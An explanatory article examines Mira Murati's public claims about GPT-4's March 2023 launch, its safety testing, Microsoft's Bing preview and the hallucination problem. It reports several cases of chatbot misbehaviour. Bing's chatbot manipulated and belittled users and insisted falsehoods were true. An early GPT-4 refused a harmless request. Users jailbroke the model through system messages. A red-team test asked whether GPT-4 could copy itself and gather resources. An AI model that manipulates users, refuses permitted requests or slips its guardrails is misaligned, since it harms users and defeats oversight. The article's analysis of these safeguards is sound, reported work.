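# Mira Murati's public statements on the GPT-4 launch of March 2023

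## The GPT-4 launch and what Murati said about it

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, on 14 March 2023. A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. The San Francisco company had launched the chatbot ChatGPT three and a half months earlier, and Mira Murati was its chief technology officer. From the weeks before the launch to mid-June, she talked about GPT-4 on a stage, on Twitter, on television, to a news agency and in a filmed profile. She mostly discussed the safety work before release, the model's tendency to make things up, the technical details OpenAI withheld, and the case for releasing AI systems step by step. Many of her statements can be checked against the long documents OpenAI published on launch day.

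### The model and who could use it

OpenAI built GPT-4 in two stages. In the first stage, called pre-training, the model learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous collection of documents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the text came from public sources, such as the internet, and from data that OpenAI licensed from others, nearly all of it from before September 2021. The model learned from text that included wrong answers and bad arguments as well as good ones. After this stage, it may respond to a question with text that has little to do with what the person wanted. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, that this base model needs careful prompting even to treat a question as something to answer.

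The second stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers that would get high ratings. In an Associated Press interview that ran as SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, Murati described this as OpenAI trying to "amplify what's considered good behavior" and do the reverse with bad behaviour. RLHF mostly changes how the model responds and adds little to what it knows. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

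RLHF is one method of alignment, which means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. Red teaming, which OpenAI also calls adversarial testing, means having people attack or probe a system to find its faults before others do. A hallucination is a confident but made-up statement by a model.

OpenAI led its publicity with exam results. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, around the 10th. But GPT-4 got 2 out of 5 on Advanced Placement English Literature, no better than GPT-3.5, and its rating on the competitive programming site Codeforces was below the 5th percentile. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers to 5,214 user prompts, people preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. This clear but modest advantage fits OpenAI's remark that the difference "can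 be subtle" in casual conversation.

OpenAI limited access to GPT-4 at launch. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got the model with a usage cap; *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), published in Fortune, put the subscription price at $20 a month. Developers had to join a waitlist for OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Once admitted, they paid 3 cents per thousand tokens of prompt and 6 cents per thousand tokens of reply, and could send only text. Researchers studying alignment or the social impact of AI could apply for subsidised access. GPT-4 could also take images as input, but OpenAI gave that feature to only one partner. *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 multi-modal generative AI model with a sense of humor* (2023) identifies the partner as Be My Eyes, a service for blind and partially sighted people, which used it in a feature called Virtual Volunteer.

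Murati later offered these terms as evidence of care. In April she told the Associated Press that the rollout had been slow and coordinated and that GPT-4 was "not easily accessible to everyone". That description was partly fair, although anyone in a supported country with $20 could subscribe. The terms are weaker evidence of caution, because a company short of computing power would have rationed GPT-4 in much the same way whether or not it was worried about harm. In the announcement, OpenAI attributed the usage cap to demand and system performance and said it expected to be "severely capacity constrained". It planned to admit developers at a pace that balanced capacity with demand, and hoped to offer some free use later. The image feature supports Murati's claim better, since OpenAI said it was working with one partner to prepare the feature for wider release.

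### Murati's part in it

Murati trained as a mechanical engineer and worked at Tesla and at Leap Motion, a maker of hand-tracking devices, before she joined OpenAI in 2018. Women's Agenda's *Meet the most powerful woman in AI right now* gives her titles there: vice-president of applied AI and partnerships at first, and from the end of 2020 senior vice-president of research, products and partnerships. She became chief technology officer in May 2022. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, presented the title as recognition of her leadership across those functions over the previous 18 months. (Sam Altman was, and remained at the GPT-4 launch, the chief executive.)

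By the spring of 2023, the Associated Press was describing Murati as the head of OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, and said she had led the development and launch of GPT-4. She said she led "all of the technical teams". Women's Agenda went further and put her in charge of a workforce of 375, but Fast Company's *How OpenAI CTO Mira Murati became one of tech’s most influential innovators* counted the same number of people at the company's whole headquarters.

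The GPT-4 technical report ends with several pages of credits, sorted by kind of work: pre-training, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, and deployment. Murati is not listed under any of these. OpenAI put her under "Additional contributions", with Altman, Katie Mayer, Bob McGrew, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Peter Welinder, and did not specify what any of the six contributed. This credit fits her job as an executive and does not show that her part was small. But when she describes the training or the red teaming, she is speaking for teams she directed, so the detailed evidence has to come from the people who ran the tests.

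### The record by date

These are her statements on GPT-4, with two from late March 2023 that concern other matters:

- Shortly before the launch, in an interview for Fast Company. Asked about the coming model, she answered, "I think less hype would be good"; the remark appears in Fast Company's *6 things to know about OpenAI’s Mira Murati*.
- Also shortly before the launch, at the designer Diane von Furstenberg's Women in Charge summit in New York. In a conversation with Stephanie Mehta, which Fast Company reported the following week, Murati said that OpenAI brings models to the public early so that people can work out how to adapt to them.
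- 14 March, on Twitter. She announced GPT-4 in a post of two sentences and a link.
- Mid-March, on ABC News, in a report built around an interview with Altman. She talked about the model's reasoning and about learning from users.
- Late March, on Twitter and to Reuters. She announced plugins, which let ChatGPT look up current information and use outside services, and she welcomed her own appointment to the board of Unlearn.AI, a health company.
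- April, to the Associated Press. She said that OpenAI "did not rush out GPT-4", and rejected an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training more powerful models.
- 15 June, in "The Circuit", Emily Chang's interview series for Bloomberg. She said that OpenAI had held the model back to work on it, and named hallucination as one of her main worries.

ABC photographed Altman with its correspondent Rebecca Jarvis on 15 March. It published the written story, Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), on 16 March, and dated the 21-minute video, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO, CTO on risks and how AI will reshape society* (2023), to 17 March. Most of the memorable lines in the written story are Altman's. He said that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of its technology, warned about hallucinations, and recommended thinking of the model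 as a reasoning engine.

Murati said that training a model to predict the next word had produced an "understanding of language", and that one of the biggest changes from GPT-3.5 was an "emergent ability to reason better". In this field, "emergent" usually describes an ability that appears as models grow, although nobody trained for it directly. The technical report has at least one result that fits. On hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also listed "simple reasoning errors" among the model's limitations, and found them hard to reconcile with its competence elsewhere. Murati's comparison with GPT-3.5 therefore holds up, as long as "better" isn't taken to mean "reliable".

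Murati's appearance on "The Circuit" dates from 2023, though a transcript in circulation, *Meet the Mind Behind ChatGPT* (2025), carries the date of a re-upload, 14 April 2025. A Vietnamese listing of the original video, Bloomberg Originals' *Bên trong OpenAI, Kiến trúc sư của ChatGPT* (2023), gives 15 June 2023, and the longer podcast version, The Circuit's *Inside OpenAI, the Architect of ChatGPT* (2023), came out a day later. The recording is probably some weeks older, because Murati talks about ChatGPT's web browsing as a recent feature in alpha testing.

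The 2025 transcript also misidentifies the speaker at least once. It attributes to Murati the statement that some of the training data is biased and some may be incorrect. In the podcast, Chang says this while leading up to a question about misinformation.

### The post of 14 March

Murati's launch-day post is the shortest item on the list and the only one in which she chose every word. The blogger Christian embedded it with its date and text. Murati announced "our large multimodal model" (multimodal because it accepts images as well as text) and said it performed at a human level on a range of professional and academic tests. She wrote that "iterative alignment and adversarial testing" had produced OpenAI's "best-ever model on factuality, steerability, and safety". Steerability is how easily a user or developer can direct the model's style and task. The post linked to OpenAI's announcement.

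Nearly all of this wording comes from the first paragraph of the announcement. OpenAI had described its results as its best ever "(though far from perfect)", and Murati left out the parenthesis. Willison (2023) copied the passage to his blog the same day, including the parenthesis, so OpenAI did not add it afterwards. Murati also dropped OpenAI's concession that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", which directly precedes and qualifies the claim of human-level performance.

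The importance of these cuts is easy to overstate. Her two sentences come to roughly 250 characters before the link, and Twitter's standard limit was 280, so the parenthesis would not have fitted unless she cut something else. "Best-ever" also compares GPT-4 only with OpenAI's earlier models, which does not mean that it is good. A reader who followed the link saw both qualifications immediately. But Altman did include caveats in a post that day, which Guzman quoted. He called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited" and said that it seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. Murati had just asked for less hype, yet anyone who read only her post saw the claims without the caveats.

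The change of one word matters more than either omission. Murati wrote "safety" where OpenAI had written "refusing to go outside of guardrails". Refusal is a narrow behaviour, which OpenAI measured by giving the model requests that its rules forbid and counting how often the model complied. The company reported a large improvement over GPT-3.5. Safety also covers harms that the rules do not anticipate and harms that come from people trusting the model too much. A model can get better at refusing while its greater ability creates new dangers, and OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that GPT-4's new capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces". The published results support OpenAI's wording but do not settle whether GPT-4 was, overall, the safest model the company had made.

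The closest thing to a score for steerability is the 70.2% preference in the blind comparison, which measured how well answers matched what users wanted. OpenAI's main example of steerability was the system message, an instruction that a developer uses to set the model's role and tone before a conversation starts. But OpenAI warned that system messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its rules. The feature that made GPT-4 easier to direct also gave people a way around its guardrails, yet Murati's post lists steerability and safety side by side as though both had simply improved.

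Murati later used the qualifying words she had left out, telling Chang on The Circuit that GPT-4 was "far from perfect" and that OpenAI was still working on it.

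## The six months of safety work before release

In late March 2023, about a week after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. When the Associated Press asked Murati about the letter in an April interview, which SecurityWeek carried, she said that OpenAI "did not rush out GPT-4". She said the company had taken six months "to just focus entirely on the safe development and deployment" of the model, and then carried out "a very coordinated and slow rollout".

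Murati called some of the risks in the letter "completely valid", without saying which, and said OpenAI had talked about them openly for years. But she doubted that signing a letter would build safety mechanisms or coordinate the companies, and she wanted regulation and shared standards among developers instead. She also called some of the letter's statements about GPT-4 and GPT-5 "just plain untrue", and said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. If so, OpenAI already expected to do much of what the letter asked of it, though its plans could change and the letter asked every developer to stop immediately.

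### What OpenAI did between August and March

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. It described their work in the system card, the part of the GPT-4 documents that covers risks, tests and safeguards. More than 50 experts took part from fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law and healthcare. They worked with early versions that had few safeguards and later ones with some of the safeguards in place. They did not work on the base model, which they had found too awkward to test effectively.

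OpenAI tested in rounds. It first guessed where the worst risks lay, had the experts probe those areas, added safeguards and tested again. Its staff ran their own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before the release.

The experts working on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. The model could re-engineer some harmful biochemical compounds that were already public, but the testers could not get it to design new ones, and its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. The cybersecurity experts found that it could explain weaknesses in short pieces of code but did badly at writing attacks that exploited them. It could draft convincing phishing emails if given background on the target.

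OpenAI used these findings to retrain the model. In one test, an expert asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home from simple ingredients, and the early version gave the steps and a chemical scheme. OpenAI then collected more training data on such requests, and the launch version refused to answer.

After ordinary RLHF, the model might still give advice on committing a crime or refuse a harmless request, because OpenAI's instructions to the raters did not cover every case. The company added safety-related prompts to the training, along with what it called rule-based reward models, which were copies of GPT-4 working as classifiers. A classifier compared each answer from the model in training with rules written by a person, often laid out like a multiple-choice question. It could then label the answer as a proper refusal, an evasive or rambling refusal, disallowed content, or a safe reply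 that did not refuse. The model received a reward for properly refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that OpenAI knew were harmless.

Without that last rule, training could have produced a model that refused far too many requests. The early version would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. A later version warned about smoking and then suggested places such as duty-free shops.

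Murati told the Associated Press that OpenAI intervened "at each stage", starting with the training data. Her example of a data change came from the image generator DALL-E, but her description also fits GPT-4. OpenAI removed some sexual material from GPT-4's pre-training text, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and built classifiers to help the company spot abuse after release.

### What the tests showed

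By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. On sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm, it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often. The company also tested both models on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing whether a model produces toxic text. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

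These are large improvements, but the first two figures are relative. An 82% reduction still leaves nearly one in five of the old failures, and readers can't work out from the percentage alone how common those failures were. OpenAI also wrote the policies, built the tests and reported the scores.

OpenAI was fairly open about the failures that remained. It described its safeguards as "brittle in some cases" and published an example of the launch version failing to refuse a request for a statement of hatred for Jews that Twitter would not take down. The early version had responded to the same request with euphemisms, and the launch version wrote a politely worded sentence expressing dislike of people who follow Judaism.

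OpenAI also wrote that the experts' work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience. The company acknowledged that their backgrounds probably steered their work towards risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. The system card did not cover image input, although Murati called the model multimodal in her launch post.

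In one of the outside tests, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. But the center never had the version that OpenAI released, so its result applies to the public model only if the later changes made no difference.

Two of the experts later discussed their concerns publicly. Aviv Ovadya, who studies the effects of technology on society, argued in Wired in March 2023 that red teaming was valuable but not enough. He said it helps a company repair its model but does little for the institutions the model will affect, and he wanted developers to help build defences for those institutions. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, was more concerned about the supervision. In November 2023 he recounted taking his worries to a member of OpenAI's board and finding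 that this person had not tried GPT-4. This is one tester's recollection of an early stage of the work, but it raises a doubt, which refusal scores cannot resolve, about whether the people who could stop a release knew what the testers knew.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that the safeguards were good enough. In an interview with Kahn (2023) for *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says ...*, he asked, "The model is flawed, ok, but how flawed?" He said the safeguards, the terms of use, the monitoring for abuse and the better test results had together persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

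### How long the work took, and what it was for

OpenAI has given two figures for the length of the work. In an early version of the system card, it wrote of "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". The current version gives six months, with a note that some of the safety work began earlier. Training ended in August 2022, between six and a half and seven and a half months before the release on 14 March 2023. The eight-month figure would therefore have to include work that OpenAI did while the model was still training, which the note makes plausible.

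Murati therefore used the lower figure, and "six" if anything understates the time. But the figure does not show how much safety work delayed the release. Any developer that spends half a year turning a base model into a product will do some safety work, and an outsider cannot tell how much sooner it would have released the model without that work. Six months was not a natural stopping point either, since forecasters recruited by OpenAI expected that a further six months' delay would slow the AI race.

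The word "entirely" is much harder to defend. Ryan Lowe, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, told Kahn that after pre-training, the company had spent about six months making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. Some of the feedback came from users of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched partway through that period. Kahn pointed out that this data gave OpenAI a commercial advantage, since rivals without such a popular chatbot would struggle to match it.

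Murati might answer, with some justification, that safety and ease of use are not separate jobs, since RLHF serves both. She made a related point to the Associated Press, arguing that a model has to understand a direction before it can follow one. But a newspaper reader who hears that a company spent six months "entirely" on safe development will picture a finished product held back while people checked it for dangers. Lowe described work that also made the product better to use, and the public was already using GPT-4 by the time the six months ended.

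### Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner and investor, opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot. Two weeks later, it said that more than a million people in 169 countries had access. In the week of the GPT-4 launch, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported.

The limits that Murati cited, such as the developers' waitlist, applied only to OpenAI's own release. An early version of the model had reached many people through Bing about a month before OpenAI's staff ran their tests of 10 March, which is a serious problem for the claim of a "slow rollout". Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insisted that false information was true and tried to persuade users to leave their spouses.

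Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's team had urged Microsoft to move slowly with Bing and warned of the risks of releasing a chatbot based on the unfinished model too early. Microsoft went ahead. The report helps defend Murati against the charge of rushing, because OpenAI apparently saw the danger and warned Microsoft, but it doesn't support her description of the rollout as "very coordinated", since the partner with the widest reach had gone against OpenAI's advice.

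### The test in India

Microsoft had also tested its chatbot in India before the preview. Fortune (2023) reported in February that a user there named Gupta had met the same kind of hostility months earlier. The chatbot told him he was "alone and powerless" and, when he considered sharing screenshots, "either delusional or paranoid". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had said of Sydney's behaviour that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be true, but a limited trial had already revealed them. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian trial at first.

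Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher credited in the GPT-4 technical report, made the link to GPT-4 public in June 2024. He told the New York Times (Roose, 2024) that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian test contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the deployment safety board, which the two companies had set up to review models for major risks before release. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

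Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied this, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he withdrew the denial and confirmed that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, which "mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. He said the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. The NZ Herald's reprint of the article has only the original denial.

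Shaw's wording leaves some doubt about which model Gupta was talking to, because the trial may have mixed GPT-4's output with other results. The procedural failure occurred either way. In an October 2023 policy document for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) had presented the joint board as a check on advanced models before release. It dated the board's processes to 2021 and named GPT-4 among the models that had gone through them. That account could still be accurate, since the board did review GPT-4, but a check before release loses much of its value if a version of the model reaches users first.

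According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's board of directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board, a separate body, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors about the test in India. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian release among the red flags that led the directors to briefly dismiss him in November 2023.

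The lawsuit in that title brought the episode into a federal court in Oakland in May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing over its change from a non-profit into a commercial company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified that she did not think the model had posed a huge risk in India. She was concerned about the precedent, because the company would need safety processes that people reliably followed once its models became more powerful. Her assessment seems right. No one has shown that the trial in India did serious harm, but the lapse still matters because OpenAI had cited its careful deployment as a reason not to pause.

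OpenAI answered mostly in general terms. Its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. In 2024 its spokeswoman Lindsey Held had told Roose that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". Neither reply addresses the missing review. Roose and TechCrunch do not connect Murati with the Indian test, which Microsoft decided to run. But she led OpenAI's safety and product teams when she described the rollout to the Associated Press, and she did not mention India or Bing.

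### Murati's testimony about the safety board

Murati also gave evidence about the deployment safety board in the Musk case. In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, the day before Campbell testified, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the board. The lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting ...*).

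The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, a successor that OpenAI announced in November 2023, not the GPT-4 launched in March. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it based on earlier magazine reporting. Murati also said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and found that his account did not match Altman's. She called this a "misalignment" between the two men.

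Peters, in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that Murati testified Altman had lied to her. In the quoted testimony, she said only that his statement was untrue, which could have come from a misunderstanding rather than an intention to deceive. An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal". KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury later sided with Altman against Musk, but that dispute was over OpenAI's non-profit origins, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the review.

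The testimony concerns a later model, so it does not contradict what Murati said about GPT-4 in April 2023, but it gives less reason to rely on her assurance. She had asked the public to trust OpenAI's internal precautions over an outside pause. Within months, according to her sworn testimony, the chief executive gave her false information about whether one of those precautions applied, and she found out only because she asked the lawyer herself.

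## Hallucinations and the limits she acknowledged

Murati did not bring up Bing with the Associated Press, but she talked openly about another weakness of OpenAI's models, their tendency to make things up. She had already done so in February, before GPT-4 came out, in TIME's interview *The Creator of ChatGPT Thinks AI Should Be Regulated* (2023). She described ChatGPT as a big neural network that had learned "to predict the next word" and said that, like other large language models, "it may make up facts". When the interviewer added that it did so very confidently, Murati agreed and called this "a core challenge".

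Murati's remedy at that point was dialogue. She said OpenAI had picked this format because a user who thinks an answer is wrong can object, and the model can then reconsider it. This only helps users who already suspect a mistake, and it doesn't help them reliably, at least with GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in the launch documents that GPT-4 could "double-down on incorrect information" and could also be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from a user. An objection might therefore fail to correct a wrong answer or lead the model to abandon a right one.

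On ABC in mid-March, Murati praised GPT-4's reasoning and said that OpenAI wanted its models to "see and understand the world more like we do". In Good Morning America's written story, Altman warned that the model would "confidently state things as if they were facts" when they were made up, and said that people should not use it as a primary source of accurate information. Murati's remarks in the story do not mention hallucination.

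Murati gave her own warning in June, on "The Circuit". According to GoTranscript's *Inside OpenAI*, she told Emily Chang that one of the things she was "most worried about" was the ability of models like GPT-4 to make things up convincingly, and that people could not "blindly rely" on the output. Chang also asked why ChatGPT didn't sometimes say "I don't know". Murati's reply began, "The goal is not to predict the next word reliably or safely". The wording is awkward, but she seems to have meant that training rewards a model for predicting text, which doesn't ensure that the text is correct. She added that with such general abilities it was "very difficult to handle some of the limitations, such as what is correct".

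### Why likely text is not always true

Murati's explanation is correct but incomplete. A model learns which words tend to follow others, so when thousands of documents repeat a fact, the likely continuation is also the true one. When the documents barely mention a fact, the model may have learned only what an answer looks like. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

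It is tempting to blame errors of this kind on bad training data, and bad data certainly adds to them. But Kalai and colleagues proved that a model would make errors even if every document it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them errors picked at random, and ask which are which. Any language model can do this sorting: count a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. A model that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and this shows up when it writes. The result is a lower bound:

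error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − miscalibration

The second term on the right is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies, and ordinary pre-training tends to make it small. The remaining quantity, the sorting error, is large for birthdays because no pattern connects a person's name with a date, so a model that has never seen the date has no basis for identifying it.

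The theory also gives a rough idea of how often this should happen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pre-training. The number of facts that appear once is used to estimate how many never appear, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

This analysis corrects Murati's account in one respect. She stressed next-word prediction, but Kalai and colleagues found that the errors come from fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, whatever order it produces the words in. They ruled out word-by-word prediction as the cause because people also speak one word at a time.

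A bigger gap in her account is that pre-training explains the mistakes of a raw model, while Chang was asking about a finished product that OpenAI had spent months retraining after that stage. The mathematics doesn't prevent a developer from building a system that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor chatbot.

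The paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that many hallucinations survive later training because the usual tests reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure would then expect to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it does better to abstain.

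Three of the four people who made this argument worked at OpenAI, and it is convenient for a company because it spreads the blame across the whole field. But a developer can choose its own measures for training and release. OpenAI led its publicity for GPT-4 with exam results, including the SAT, the GRE and Advanced Placement exams, all of which had once penalised wrong answers.

### How far reasoning helps

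Better reasoning, which Murati emphasised on ABC, removes some of these errors. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten trials. The question was difficult because models take in text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before it answers, avoided the problem by spelling the word out letter by letter, and correctly counted one.

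A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, so it needs to look the fact up or say that it doesn't have it. Murati demonstrated the first option to Chang by having ChatGPT browse the web to check a claim. Altman hoped that a model would eventually use both the internet and its own reasoning to tell fact from fiction.

OpenAI also told ABC, in the broadcaster's paraphrase, that the model hallucinates partly because it uses "deductive reasoning rather than memorization". This explanation is hard to reconcile with the letter-counting example, where more reasoning reduced errors, or with the birthday example, where the model lacked a fact.

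### What OpenAI measured

The technical report supports one claim in Murati's launch post, that GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model yet on factuality. OpenAI compared it with three versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, using nine sets of questions it had designed to be difficult. GPT-4 beat the latest of the three by 19 percentage points. In the system card, OpenAI reported the same 19-point gain for avoiding false statements about the world, and a 29-point gain for sticking to a text the user supplies, for example by not inventing details in a summary.

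A gain of 19 percentage points doesn't show how often the model was right, but OpenAI also said that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give accurate information. If both figures describe the same test, accuracy rose from 47.5% to 66.5%, since 19 is 40% of 47.5, and about a third of the answers still failed. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI may have calculated the two figures from different data. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the failure rate in everyday use was probably lower.

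GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a public test that pairs questions with tempting false answers, bear more directly on what Murati said about reasoning. GPT-4 correctly answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks, despite the saying. But when asked for the surname of a guitarist and rock singer named Elvis who was the son of an actor, it chose Presley instead of Perkins. The error shows how a likely answer can differ from the true one, since "Presley" follows "Elvis" far more often than any other surname does.

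Before RLHF, GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly afterwards. Since GPT-4's exam abilities came mainly from pre-training, it seems that greater capability alone did not make the model much better at resisting popular falsehoods, and that human ratings made most of the difference. This conclusion is tentative because OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained questions from TruthfulQA.

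RLHF also made GPT-4's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, using the probability the model gave to each of the options A to D as the measure of confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. GPT-4 was close to well calibrated after pre-training, but its calibration was significantly worse after the later stages of training.

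So the raw model's probabilities helped indicate when it was likely to be wrong, but some of that information was lost before the model became a product. This makes Murati's answer to Chang look incomplete. Models have difficulty determining what is correct, but GPT-4 began with a fairly good measure of its own uncertainty, at least on multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT users never saw the probabilities, and turning them into a plain "I don't know" in conversation is a further step.

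### Why a better model can be more dangerous

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that hallucinations "can become more dangerous as models become more truthful", because users who find a model right about things they know begin to trust it about things they don't. OpenAI called the result overreliance, and it complicates Murati's advice not to rely blindly on the model. GPT-4's mistakes were also more believable than those of earlier models, because it wrote in an authoritative tone and often surrounded an error with accurate detail.

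Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a wary user checks 80% of its answers and catches every error among them. The user misses four errors. If a better model gets only 10 wrong, but the user trusts it more and checks only 40%, six errors go unnoticed. The user then believes more false answers even though the model makes half as many errors. OpenAI's factuality scores do not measure whether people become this much less careful.

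Murati warned users to stay alert, but OpenAI expected them to become less alert as the model improved. OpenAI's early studies suggested that hedged answers might also encourage overreliance, because users come to trust a model that seems careful. The studies also suggested that users may stop noticing the hedges over time. The company asked developers who built on GPT-4 to explain its limits to their customers and to avoid implying that it was human.

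That last piece of advice is in tension with Murati's defence of the word "hallucination". Chang asked her why OpenAI used such a human term for a machine that was "just making mistakes". Murati replied that many of the model's abilities were "quite human-like", and that people who don't know an answer often make one up and "rarely say, I don't know". OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to the system card that the term could make the model seem human and give people a wrong idea of how it learns.

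Her comparison has some merit. Kalai and colleagues make a similar one, likening the model to a student who bluffs in an exam. But they add that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where making up a birthday soon leads to embarrassment, while developers judge models mainly by exams. "Rarely" is also too strong, since people often admit ignorance. Murati did tell Chang a moment later that AI was "a different kind of intelligence" and that it was important to distinguish its output from a person's.

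### How often current models guess

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong guesses. All but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly.

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the correct answer, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all its answers are false. In September 2026, the firm reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI had therefore greatly reduced guessing without adding much knowledge, as one would expect if guessing depends largely on training.

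Artificial Analysis (2026) then announced in late October that it had revised its questions, so later rates are not strictly comparable. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 50% on the new version for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, or between four and five of every hundred questions asked. The firm does not give Opus 5.5's accuracy in the same report, but its overall scores for the two Gemini models equal the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the same holds for Opus 5.5, which scored 48, it got about 65 questions in a hundred right, more than Carbon, and 17 wrong, nearly four times as many as Carbon.

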